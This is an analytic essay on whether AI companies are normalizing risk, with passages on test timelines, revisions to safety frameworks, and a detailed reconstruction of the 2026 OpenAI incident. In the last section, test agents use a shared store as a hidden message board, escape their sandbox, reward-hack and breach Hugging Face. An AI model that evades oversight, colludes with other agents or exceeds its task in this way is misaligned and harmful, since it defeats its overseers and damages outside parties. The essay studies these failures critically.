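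Other work remained unfinished for reasons that had less to do with haste. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it could not complete an exact comparison between its own scaffold and OpenAI's because of an infrastructure problem. METR doubted that the missing comparison would change its conclusions much. OpenAI reported taking more time for GPT-5.6. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes "multiple weeks" of looking for weaknesses in the model's safeguards and repairing them. Testing the safeguards doesn't replace a search for unknown abilities, though.

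Such admissions are hard to count fairly because a company that discloses its shortcuts will appear to take more of them than one that discloses nothing. If critics punish only the company that discloses, companies will probably disclose less in the next system card. A standard line in every system card reporting any unfinished tests, or stating that there were none, would help readers interpret an omission.

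### Is the baseline falling?

The testing time that OpenAI treated as normal arguably fell between 2023 and the spring of 2025. After GPT-4o, staff called a one-week test a mistake and the company promised more time. Less than a year later, METR had a week to test GPT-4.5 and some testers had days to test o3. By then OpenAI's head of safety systems was defending the pace as a good balance. If the two rounds of testing were comparable, the company now accepted what it had recently considered an exception. William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI in February 2024, had already noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work to meet launch dates, so GPT-4o was probably not the first case.

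The argument has two gaps. First, OpenAI never published a minimum test period, even in its 2025 account of external testing, so the short tests didn't break a written standard for test length. GPT-4's six months of testing were one company's practice with one model, and may have been unusually long. Second, no one has produced a record of OpenAI staff citing GPT-4o's one-week test as a reason to accept a short test of o3. The shuttle program does have a record of such reasoning, because Marshall cited an earlier review when it accepted the damage of January 1985.

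Changes in method account for some of the decline. OpenAI moved much of its testing into the training period, and METR plans to assess each company periodically for the risk of losing control of its systems, instead of focusing on one model at a time (METR, 2025). But these changes do not explain why the GPT-4o team felt rushed, or why outside testers in 2026 ran out of time and access before they finished.

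The most likely explanation is that testing methods improved while expectations fell, and the improvement made the fall harder to notice. Each time a company automates a test, it can honestly report that it needs fewer days, and few people will notice if it cuts slightly more time than the automation saved. The trend appears reversible, since METR got more access to GPT-5 and was given the final version of GPT-5.6.

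The late safety documents, by contrast, look more like a series of lapses than a baseline that keeps falling. The gaps of 2025 had different causes at three companies, and by 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were publishing cards with their leading models or even before general release. Publication dates may be easier to defend than testing time, because anyone can notice that a card is missing on launch day, while hardly anyone outside the company can tell that testing was cut by a week.

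## Relaxed thresholds and rewritten commitments

AI companies' safety frameworks are public, unlike the number of days their staff spend on a test. The companies date each version, and Anthropic keeps its old ones online, so readers can compare versions to see what changed. It is harder to tell whether a company made a change because it had learned something or because it had got used to the risk.

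### Level, measurement and response

The café owner could relax the refrigerator rule in three ways. The first is to change the level by writing 7 °C on the card instead of 5 °C. The other two leave the number on the card unchanged. The owner could change the measurement by removing the thermometer and letting the cook judge by touch, or keep the thermometer but weaken the response by telling the cook to serve warm food before noon instead of throwing it out.

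An AI company can likewise redefine a dangerous ability so that fewer models count as having it, or promise fewer safeguards for those that do. Companies often change how they measure an ability after a test becomes saturated, meaning that new models get nearly everything right. A model with a perfect score on a biology quiz might help someone make a weapon, but the score doesn't show that it would, so staff have to weigh other evidence.

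Staff judgment isn't always more lenient than a test. In August 2026, OpenAI spent a few days testing Astra and consulting experts, then concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). But outsiders can compare two scores more easily than two judgments, so gradual change is harder to spot once a company relies on judgment.

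### Anthropic's policy up to 2025

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

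In October 2024 Anthropic mainly changed how it judged whether a model was close to a danger threshold. Until then, staff were supposed to run tests chosen in advance and leave a safety buffer, so that they would have warning while a model was still well short of the threshold. The buffer was a factor of six in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. Anthropic dropped the fixed tests and the sixfold figure, and instead required staff to make the case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It argued that tests chosen in advance could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that nobody could yet calculate the right buffer with confidence.

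In the same announcement, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer, so it was removing a requirement it had not fully met. Among the published revisions, this comes closest to changing a standard to match existing practice. Still, Anthropic disclosed the lapse, and its argument about the science may well be right.

The October revision also weakened the response to a model that could copy itself and survive without human help. Under the 2023 policy, such a model automatically triggered stricter safeguards. Under the revision, it would trigger only more testing and faster preparation, because Anthropic had decided that the abilities it first had in mind did not call for the stricter safeguards. Other parts of the policy became more demanding, as Anthropic added a threshold for AI research and introduced written reports on models' abilities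 and safeguards.

In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. It would instead reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to stricter safeguards.

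On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to prevent the theft of a model's files. The standard already didn't cover theft by highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. After the change, it also didn't cover theft by any other sophisticated insider or by any insider whom a state had compromised. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger from weapons knowledge was large numbers of people getting unguarded answers. It argued that people were more likely to get these through a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats a model's safeguards in general, than through a stolen copy, and that few employees could steal one anyway. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

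### The end of the pledge to halt

In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It withdrew that pledge on February 24, 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone. GovAI called Version 3.0 the policy's most significant update yet.

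Anthropic said its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. An extensive laboratory trial did not settle the question, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they end.

Anthropic also blamed the US federal government's shift in attention to competitiveness, and said that the safeguards for later thresholds might be impossible without help from others. RAND, a research institute, describes its highest standard for protecting a model's files as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the later safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy. According to Firstpost, it was blunter in a statement to Business Insider, citing "heightened competition" and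 a lack of effective regulation.

Anthropic replaced the pledge with promises of regular Risk Reports, outside review of some of them, and a public roadmap of safety goals. It wrote that it would try not to weaken those goals just because it had missed them, and that it would keep old roadmaps online. This is a good defense against drift because the old goals can serve as a fixed reference, but Anthropic does not treat the goals as hard commitments.

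Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. One is when it has a dangerously capable model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one. The other is when it has strong evidence that all its relevant rivals can make a strong case for safety, but it can't yet match them. Neither promise covers a close race with a careless rival, which is when the pressure to relax would be greatest. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause in other circumstances too.

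Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. The employee who led the policy's rewrite disagreed in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointing out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The employee conceded that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". A commenter on LessWrong replied that Anthropic's staff had never described the policy to them as conditional on what rivals did, and that the company could have written this directly if it was true.

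The right to revise allowed the change, but the change was still significant, because employees, regulators and rivals can't base plans on a promise that depends on what competitors do as they could on an unconditional one.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April it let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, which strengthened oversight. In May it rewrote the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, making it broader in one way and narrower in another. The February threshold covered models that could significantly help a team build weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. The new one also covers weapons about as damaging as COVID-19, but only if the model can replace the rare specialists the team would otherwise need. In July Anthropic promised to disclose every redaction in its Risk Reports, but it reduced the guaranteed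 readership of the unredacted versions from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI replaced its 2023 framework on April 15, 2025. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it promised a sharper focus on the most important risks and stronger requirements for reducing them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside comparison, found the new structure more sensible and welcomed its attention to misaligned models inside the company. However, it concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI had not specified how sure staff must be that a safeguard works.

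OpenAI also removed persuasion from the abilities it tracks. In the 2023 framework, a model reached the Critical level if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing and argued that OpenAI was still responsible for dealing with persuasion, even though society shared that responsibility.

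In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). This framework has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control as well as for cyberattacks and weapons. OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis for its own decisions.

In the most disputed addition of April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might "adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). OpenAI said it would first confirm that the overall risk had actually changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. TechCrunch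 saw the clause as a sign of growing pressure to release models quickly.

OpenAI's August 2026 rewrite of the framework, by contrast, followed the break-in at Hugging Face, a serious failure of OpenAI's own safeguards.

Google DeepMind has also added and qualified protections. In February 2025 it added recommended security levels for its thresholds and an approach to models that might deceive their operators, but it wrote that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other companies took similar ones. In September 2025 it added a threshold for harmful manipulation and paid more attention to models that might interfere with attempts to shut them down. It attributed the revisions to experience with earlier versions and discussions with outside experts.

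By February 2026, then, all three companies had made some of their protections depend on what rivals did.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

One threshold shows how level, measurement and response can move separately. Anthropic wants to know when AI begins to speed up AI research dramatically, because every other danger could then arrive faster than anyone can prepare for it. The definition has changed several times:

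| Date | What would meet the threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model that could fully automate entry-level AI research, or dramatically speed up AI progress |
| March 2025 | The same two abilities, now as separate thresholds |
| February 2026 | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | The same idea, with progress defined as growth in AI's overall abilities, not researchers' productivity |
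| July 2026 | Models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at up to five times the cost, or an observed or expected doubling of the pace of progress, probably because of AI |

Anthropic dropped the threshold for entry-level research in February 2026, two weeks after it had found it hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 crossed it. If a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic had to identify the main risks of the model pursuing bad aims and explain how it had reduced them. But Anthropic had already promised to write a report on sabotage risks for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not that model crossed the threshold. This is a sensible way to handle a failing measurement, because staff can take the precaution without first agreeing on whether a model has crossed the threshold. The new policy covers the same concern with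 a separate threshold for sabotage.

The April clarification adopted the more demanding of two readings, a doubling of the pace of progress rather than of researchers' productivity. Doubling productivity need not double the pace, because experiments also need computing power. Anthropic said on its website that the change did not significantly alter the policy, though in the policy's log it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the definition.

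*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example of what doubling the rate of progress means. If companies use three times as much computing power in a normal year and also make training three times as efficient, the combined increase is ninefold. Doubling the rate fits two such years of progress into one, which gives an 81-fold increase (9 × 9) rather than an 18-fold one.

Anthropic also changed its definition of a normal year. In February it compared progress with the fixed period from 2018 to 2024. By July it was comparing progress with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest such rate it had seen over at least three generations of models. The new comparison isolates AI's contribution better, but its baseline can change. If better hardware and more staff raised the normal increase from ninefold to 27-fold, doubling the rate of progress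 would mean a 729-fold increase instead of an 81-fold one.

In July Anthropic also ruled that the threshold would not be met if other sources of progress stopped contributing and AI tools made up the difference, keeping the overall pace the same. AI would be responsible for a large share of progress in that case, but Anthropic explained that it wanted to detect progress that feeds on itself. It admitted that this had been difficult to define.

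*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how, in under three months, Anthropic came to declare that it had met the threshold. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, though METR calculated 1.97 from the unredacted figures. On October 26, in a filing for its planned stock market listing, it warned that it might recognize a significant acceleration only after the fact. On November 2 it added that this had already happened. On November 10 it announced that "we have met this threshold", based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

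A day before that announcement, Anthropic had published a system card in which it judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is a forecast. Counting forecasts is also reasonable. Faster progress becomes visible only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waited for proof would act late. But outsiders can't check the forecast. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

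The response had changed more than the definition. Under the 2025 policy, dramatic acceleration called for safeguards beyond ASL-3, and Anthropic had pledged not to continue without adequate ones. Under the 2026 policy, it plans to do the following:

- complete ambitious research projects on security;
- keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats, including threats from staff and from AI systems;
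- assess its models' behavior systematically and test its own methods for doing so;
- find more weaknesses in its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them;
- publish the results, subject to outside review.

These plans are substantial, but Anthropic can continue training while it carries them out. It recommends that any company at this threshold make a strong argument that even a state could not steal its models and that its own top executives could not misuse them. It does not promise to meet that standard if other companies do not.

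The November announcement is evidence against the simplest account of normalization. A company that had grown comfortable with the risk could have kept arguing that 1.97 is less than two. Instead, Anthropic declared the threshold met based on a forecast, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. But nine months earlier it had removed the most burdensome consequence of meeting the threshold, so the declaration was easier to make than it would have been in 2025.

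### What OpenAI's framework obliges it to do

A company cannot visibly depart from a standard that permits almost anything. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines OpenAI's framework for firm obligations. It uses a method from the study of affordances, the actions that a tool or document makes easier or harder. The paper rates whether the framework allows, encourages, requests or, most strongly, demands each action, then compares the results with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large catalog of AI risks.

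The analysis found that OpenAI's framework requests research and evaluation for a small minority of the risks in the catalog and demands them for none. It requests systematic tests for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and self-improving AI. For nuclear and radiological weapons and for AI that goes rogue, it requests research but not systematic tests. It encourages OpenAI to release systems with a "medium" ability to cause severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also allows the chief executive to override every safety recommendation.

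The first result is less serious than it sounds, because OpenAI meant the framework for a few extreme risks and most of the catalog falls outside that scope, including many milder risks. Coggins and colleagues also mistakenly write that the chief executive, Sam Altman, co-leads the board's safety committee, which he left in September 2024. Finally, a study of wording cannot show how staff behave, since they may treat a request as binding or an order as a formality.

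The finding about overrides is more important, and it is consistent with the framework's text. If executives may override any recommendation, ten overrides in a row would break no rule. An auditor who checked only for compliance would find nothing wrong, even if the baseline had moved a long way.

### Comparing AI thresholds with nuclear ones

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) compare AI companies' thresholds with those of older dangerous industries, using history and engineering standards rather than new data. Their main example is Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found the numerical study of risk during the Cold War.

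Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks people accept in daily life. Designers would aim for one death a year per 100 million people. In a country of 340 million, the limit works out to about 34,000 deaths a year and the target to three or four. Starr thought engineers should estimate such risks, but that in a democracy the public and its representatives should decide which ones to accept.

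Khlaaf and Myers West also describe how engineers grade safety systems. A system with the lowest grade may fail up to one time in ten when it is needed, while one with the highest must fail less than one time in 10,000. AI companies define their thresholds with phrases such as "significantly help" and decide for themselves what is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that the companies justify this by citing an arms race with China, although the nuclear standards also date from an arms race.

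They also accuse the companies of changing the meaning of established terms. In traditional engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The acceptable level of risk is set beforehand. Google DeepMind instead proposed using a safety case to help set that level, so the same people could choose both the standard and how to prove that the system meets it.

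The comparison has limits. Khlaaf and Myers West are mainly concerned with military uses, where the setting is easier to define than it is for a chatbot with millions of users. Engineers can measure how often valves fail, but attackers search deliberately for a model's weak points. Numerical risk estimates can also be falsely reassuring. NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while its working engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100.

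Still, numbers would make drift easier to see. If a company reports that its filter misses one dangerous request in 200 and its next filter misses one in 50, readers can see that the miss rate has quadrupled. Describing both filters as "robust" would hide the change. The paper is less useful as evidence that drift has already happened, because it compares AI companies with other industries rather than with their own earlier practice.

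### A test for learning and normalization

Barkett and colleagues propose interpreting the revisions through four mechanisms they find in accounts of earlier disasters: production pressure, structural secrecy, false assurance from prior success, and the erosion of independent oversight, in which regulators come to rely on the companies they are supposed to check.

The Boeing 737 MAX is an example of eroded oversight. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after software repeatedly pushed their noses down because of faulty sensor data. Boeing had first designed the software for rare, steep angles of flight, then gave it more power and made it depend on a single sensor. Boeing judged each change acceptable. The Federal Aviation Administration was supposed to check the work, but Boeing's own employees did much of the checking on the agency's behalf.

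Barkett and colleagues argue that all four mechanisms are at work in AI, but the evidence for each varies. The competition is undisputed, and the companies write and enforce their own frameworks. But independent oversight of AI was weak from the beginning, so "erosion" describes it poorly. Barkett and colleagues also acknowledge that AI companies are much more aware of these dangers than NASA or Boeing was at a comparable stage.

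Barkett and colleagues admit that they "cannot offer a smoking gun". Revised policies and resigning researchers are consistent with normalization, but also with organizations that are learning under difficult conditions. They suggest that a long series of revisions could help distinguish the two. If a company is learning, its revisions should follow new safety information, and its thresholds should become stronger or more precise. If deviance is becoming normal, revisions should instead follow competitive events, the language should become more permissive, and clauses about competitors should become more firmly established. They call this a partial test and leave it to future researchers.

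### Three revisions

Three of the revisions described above are useful test cases. All three loosened a response, so the table also compares the stated reasons, the timing and any safeguards the company added.

| Revision | Stated reason | Timing | Added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI may adjust requirements if a rival lacks protections (April 2025) | A rival may already have changed the overall risk | Three weeks after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, one day before OpenAI released o3 | Public notice and other conditions on using the clause |
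| Anthropic excludes more insiders from its security standard (May 2025) | Theft by insiders adds little to the main risks | Eight days before Claude Opus 4 | None listed with the change |
| Anthropic removes its pledge to halt (February 2026) | Ambiguous tests, politics, and safeguards beyond one company's reach | Two weeks after it reported difficulty ruling out a threshold | Risk Reports, roadmap, some outside review |

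OpenAI's clause comes closest to the normalization that Barkett and colleagues predict, because a competitor's release would activate it. The clause also has a safety argument, since a refusal by OpenAI's model prevents less harm if anyone can get help with a weapon from a rival's unprotected model. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the baseline for all the others. The clause only permits a relaxation, so real evidence of normalization would be OpenAI using it several times, with each adjustment becoming the starting point for the next.

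The insider exclusion is harder to judge. Anthropic justified it with an argument about likely attackers, not a new finding, and could have made much the same argument when it wrote the standard in October 2024. This suggests that the approaching release prompted the change, though people often notice a badly drafted rule only when they are about to apply it. It would help to know whether Anthropic's security already met the old standard in May 2025. If not, the exclusion may have spared the company a delay; otherwise it had little to gain.

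The test is inconclusive for the pledge to halt, because new safety information and competitive pressure arrived together. Anthropic had learned that its own safety tests were ambiguous, but it was also in a close race, as it acknowledged. The timing does not help much either. The employee who led the rewrite had been pushing for it for about a year, so events in February 2026 cannot have been the original cause.

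Anthropic's argument also challenges an assumption behind the test. Barkett and colleagues treat competition and safety evidence as separate, but Anthropic claims that competition itself affects safety, because a cautious company that stops alone leaves AI development to careless ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, acted consistently with that view in July 2026 when he joined more than 1,000 tech workers in calling for a coordinated slowdown, as reported in The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). Anthropic's claim may be correct, but it is also convenient, because it would justify almost any relaxation as long as a less careful rival exists.

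The removal of the pledge was not normalization of deviance in the strict sense, because Anthropic made one large change openly and had not first broken the pledge repeatedly without harm. The dropped sixfold buffer fits better, because practice departed from the rule before the rule changed, but a single case in one area of testing doesn't establish a pattern.

Timing is also a weak clue because companies release models so often that almost any policy revision will fall close to a rival's release. If a rival released an important model every 20 days, every date in the year would be within ten days of a release. A researcher would have to show that companies loosen their policies after such releases more often than chance would predict, but the three companies have published too few revisions to test this.

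Whether a rule was loosened or tightened can also mislead. A company should drop a safeguard it learns is useless, but a researcher who counted every relaxation as normalization would mark this as a failure. The test would work better if companies wrote down in advance what evidence would lead them to loosen or tighten each threshold. Readers could then check whether that evidence had appeared before the rule changed.

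## Warnings at OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, the models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told the models to do this. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on August 26, and its timeline shows that staff had seen signs of trouble since May. Some of the staff's daily decisions are public, with dates, which is information that a published policy doesn't contain.

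### The test environment

OpenAI ran its tests in sandboxes, computing environments meant to keep a model away from the public internet and the company's other systems. The models worked as agents that could use tools and take many steps on their own. In the main test, ExploitGym, each agent has to find and exploit a flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses for customers, as is usual in such tests.

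Many tasks required ordinary software packages, which agents fetched from an internal store instead of the internet. Many agents used the same login. Agents left notes for one another in the store and eventually used it to get online.

OpenAI had a fairly clear standard that agents should work separately and go online only where it allowed them to. Its monitoring was less strict than this standard required. The company had software that checked models' written reasoning for signs of bad behavior, but had used it mostly on agents that wrote code for staff, and much less in training and testing. As a result, models in training and testing, which had the fewest safeguards, were among the least closely monitored.

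### Late May: disallowed internet access

The trouble began on May 8, when an agent in training received a broken task that depended on online files it could not open. It tried to get around the restriction and failed. Four days later another agent with a broken task left a note in the store asking whether anyone had a file it needed. Other agents found the note and began to leave their own. By May 26 agents had reached the internet through the store.

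Around that time an internal team saw an agent using this message board, as well as instances of disallowed internet access. OpenAI does not identify the team or describe any decision that followed. The team may have reported what it saw, thought it minor, or assumed someone else was dealing with it.

Training continued anyway. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) is a chronology based on a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference. It reports that OpenAI began training a new, highly persistent model on June 11, and that this model could use the same store and read the messages that earlier agents had left.

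The delay did more damage than a similar delay would have done at NASA, where flying with a burned O-ring did not make the next ring more likely to burn. At OpenAI, agents in training were rewarded for completing tasks, and some earned the reward by forbidden routes, which made later versions of the model more likely to try them. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorized communication had risen sharply as training continued. The problem that a team noticed in May probably helped shape the model that OpenAI tested in July.

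### June 27: the run continues

On June 26 agents gained administrator rights over the store. The next day a security tool warned of suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and recognized that the agents were using the store as a message board and as a way to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

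This decision is the most similar to NASA's, because people responsible for responding to danger looked at a departure from the standard and let the work continue. OpenAI does not give their reasons or say what they compared the activity with. It could have been the sandbox's rules, which the activity plainly broke, or what agents usually do in a hacking test. Network scanning would be alarming in an ordinary office, but in a hacking test it can look like a sign that the test is working. NASA had a similar difficulty with O-ring damage after managers came to expect some of it as a side effect of the leak test.

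Staff could have thought an escape very unlikely and still had good reason to stop the run. Suppose that stopping would have meant losing one day of work, and that an escape would have done as much harm as losing 200 days. Stopping is then worthwhile if the chance of an escape is greater than one in 200, so a responder who put the chance at 2 percent should have stopped the run even though an escape was unlikely.

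### The outage and the restart

The agents' activity grew until the store stopped working late on July 4. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 5, and this time responders found that agents had taken administrator control. They took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Over two days OpenAI blocked the flaw the agents had exploited, removed the shared login from new work and restricted what agents could ask the store to do. It also reported the flaw to JFrog, the store's developer. Hacking tests resumed on July 7.

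These were real repairs, and at first they seemed to work. Three attempts to get online through the rebuilt store failed on July 6. The system was safer than it had been during the break-in that responders had just found.

However, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know at that time that the message board existed or understand the significance of the agents' communication. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote on X in August that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point". Yet responders had identified the board on June 27, eight days before they investigated the outage.

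This gap affected what counted as a sufficient repair. Closing the flaw would be enough if the problem were one flaw in one program, but agents that had spent six weeks looking for flaws and telling one another about them would probably find the next one too. They did, and were back on the internet early on July 8, about a day after testing resumed. By that afternoon they had a new message board.

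### The breach and its discovery

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, to examine the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and July 13. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI would score the test so they could cheat. Some recognized that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined anyway.

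Broken tasks were again involved. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

The agents got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and July 13. OpenAI did not notice, but Hugging Face did, and announced on July 16 that someone had attacked it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether its own data had been affected.

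On July 19 OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual activity in the company's own systems. Staff again traced it to ExploitGym and saw no sign yet of a link to Hugging Face. On July 20 responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored outside OpenAI, and alerted Hugging Face so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. The two companies realized that they were probably investigating the same attack, which had ended a week earlier. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym that day, and on July 25 it stopped all training and use of the model that had done most of the damage.

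OpenAI later found that on May 26 agents had used other people's exposed credentials to create files and run a program on Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack on the same company, but it could have served as a warning to any staff who knew about it. Before July 11, staff who knew only about the message board could have told themselves that weeks of its use had harmed nobody outside OpenAI.

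### Two employees' emails

On September 29, 2026, the *New York Times* reported that two employees had raised concerns with top executives months before the breach. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) carries the story. In emails the newspaper saw, the employees worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models would come out on time. The two employees said OpenAI added no security measures.

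Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, replied that the company takes every safety concern seriously and has channels for reporting them, according to the Chinese outlet DoNews (Yang, 2026). He also acknowledged that OpenAI needed to improve its safety work faster. This general defense does not explain why executives answered a question about monitoring by referring to the release schedule.

The employees had identified an important weakness. OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made this estimate after learning what to look for, which favors the new system. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and on June 27 the staff investigated an alert correctly but let the run continue.

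The only date given for the emails is "months before" the breach, so the employees may have written them before anyone saw the message board. Their published concern was about monitoring in general, and nothing shows that they or the executives knew agents were already getting online. If the executives didn't know, they dismissed a general concern, which is a different mistake from ignoring a known escape.

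### OpenAI's reading of the signals

OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response. It attributes the agents' behavior to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that kept working on them for a long time, and messages that drew in other agents.

The combination of an impossible task and a persistent agent may have been rare, but by July it was hard to call unexpected. By OpenAI's own dates, it had occurred on May 8, and the messages had followed within days. The scale and skill of the attack, however, were new.

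Hindsight may still make the advice of June 27 look less reasonable than it was. The public does not know how many other alerts the responders handled in June, or how many of those were harmless. If they had seen 50 similar alerts that month and all were harmless, the advice would be easier to understand. It would also be a better example of normalization, because a long run of harmless alerts teaches people to relax. Hindsight is a weaker excuse for not telling the leaders about the message board, which the responders had already identified and could report without predicting an attack.

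Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, objects that OpenAI's postmortem included no reasoning by its employees, which makes the case hard to classify. Wijk and colleagues, who conducted the outside investigation, spent six days at OpenAI and analyzed about 1,300 records of agents' work, but they concentrated on July 7 to 13, and their scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation process. Their findings are therefore good evidence about the agents but almost none about the staff. The public knows about decisions in May and June only from OpenAI and from employees who talked to reporters. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI has since dismissed safety staff who were involved in investigating the breach.

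OpenAI's planned remedies give some indirect evidence. Under the new procedure, responders are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. In June, the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it. The new procedure requires them to show that it is safe to continue, the same burden of proof Thiokol had worked under before the evening of January 27, 1986. OpenAI also promises to clarify who may pause a run and which kinds of behavior staff must report to others, presumably because not everyone knew this in June.

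### A comparison with Vaughan's cycle

The table compares Vaughan's five steps with the three occasions when OpenAI's staff saw something wrong before the breach.

| Step | Late May | June 27 | July 4–7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Agents' messages and disallowed internet access | Scanning inside the research network | Outage and an administrator-level break-in |
| Acknowledgment | None described | Security alert | Security incident opened |
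| Review | None described | Responders find the message board | Responders find the break-in, but leaders do not know about the board |
| Acceptance | None described | Staff advise that the run need not stop | Testing resumes after repairs |
| What came next | A new model begins training on June 11 | The run continues, and the store fails a week later | Agents are online again on July 8 |

Only the events of June 27 fit the whole cycle of normalization of deviance. In May, work continued after a warning sign, but that may have been because nobody made a decision, not because anyone decided to accept the risk. In July, staff did not accept the break-in. They fixed the part they understood and wrongly thought they had understood all of it.

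The cycle also depends on people knowing what happened in the previous round, because a precedent they haven't heard of can't make them relax. Marshall's documents record this link between rounds, but OpenAI has published nothing to show that the responders in June knew what the other team had seen in May, and it denies that the leaders in July knew what the responders had found in June.

Staff may have become used to agents cheating in general, not just to this message board. Agents often cheat by finding an unintended way to earn a high score, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI describes it as a common and long-standing problem that it works on constantly. An employee who has seen many agents cheat might easily classify one more as a familiar nuisance, as NASA's managers classified the foam strike as "in family". That would be a serious case of normalization, because agents that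 cooperate to escape a sandbox are far more dangerous than an agent that looks up an answer. No published document confirms this guess about what staff thought.

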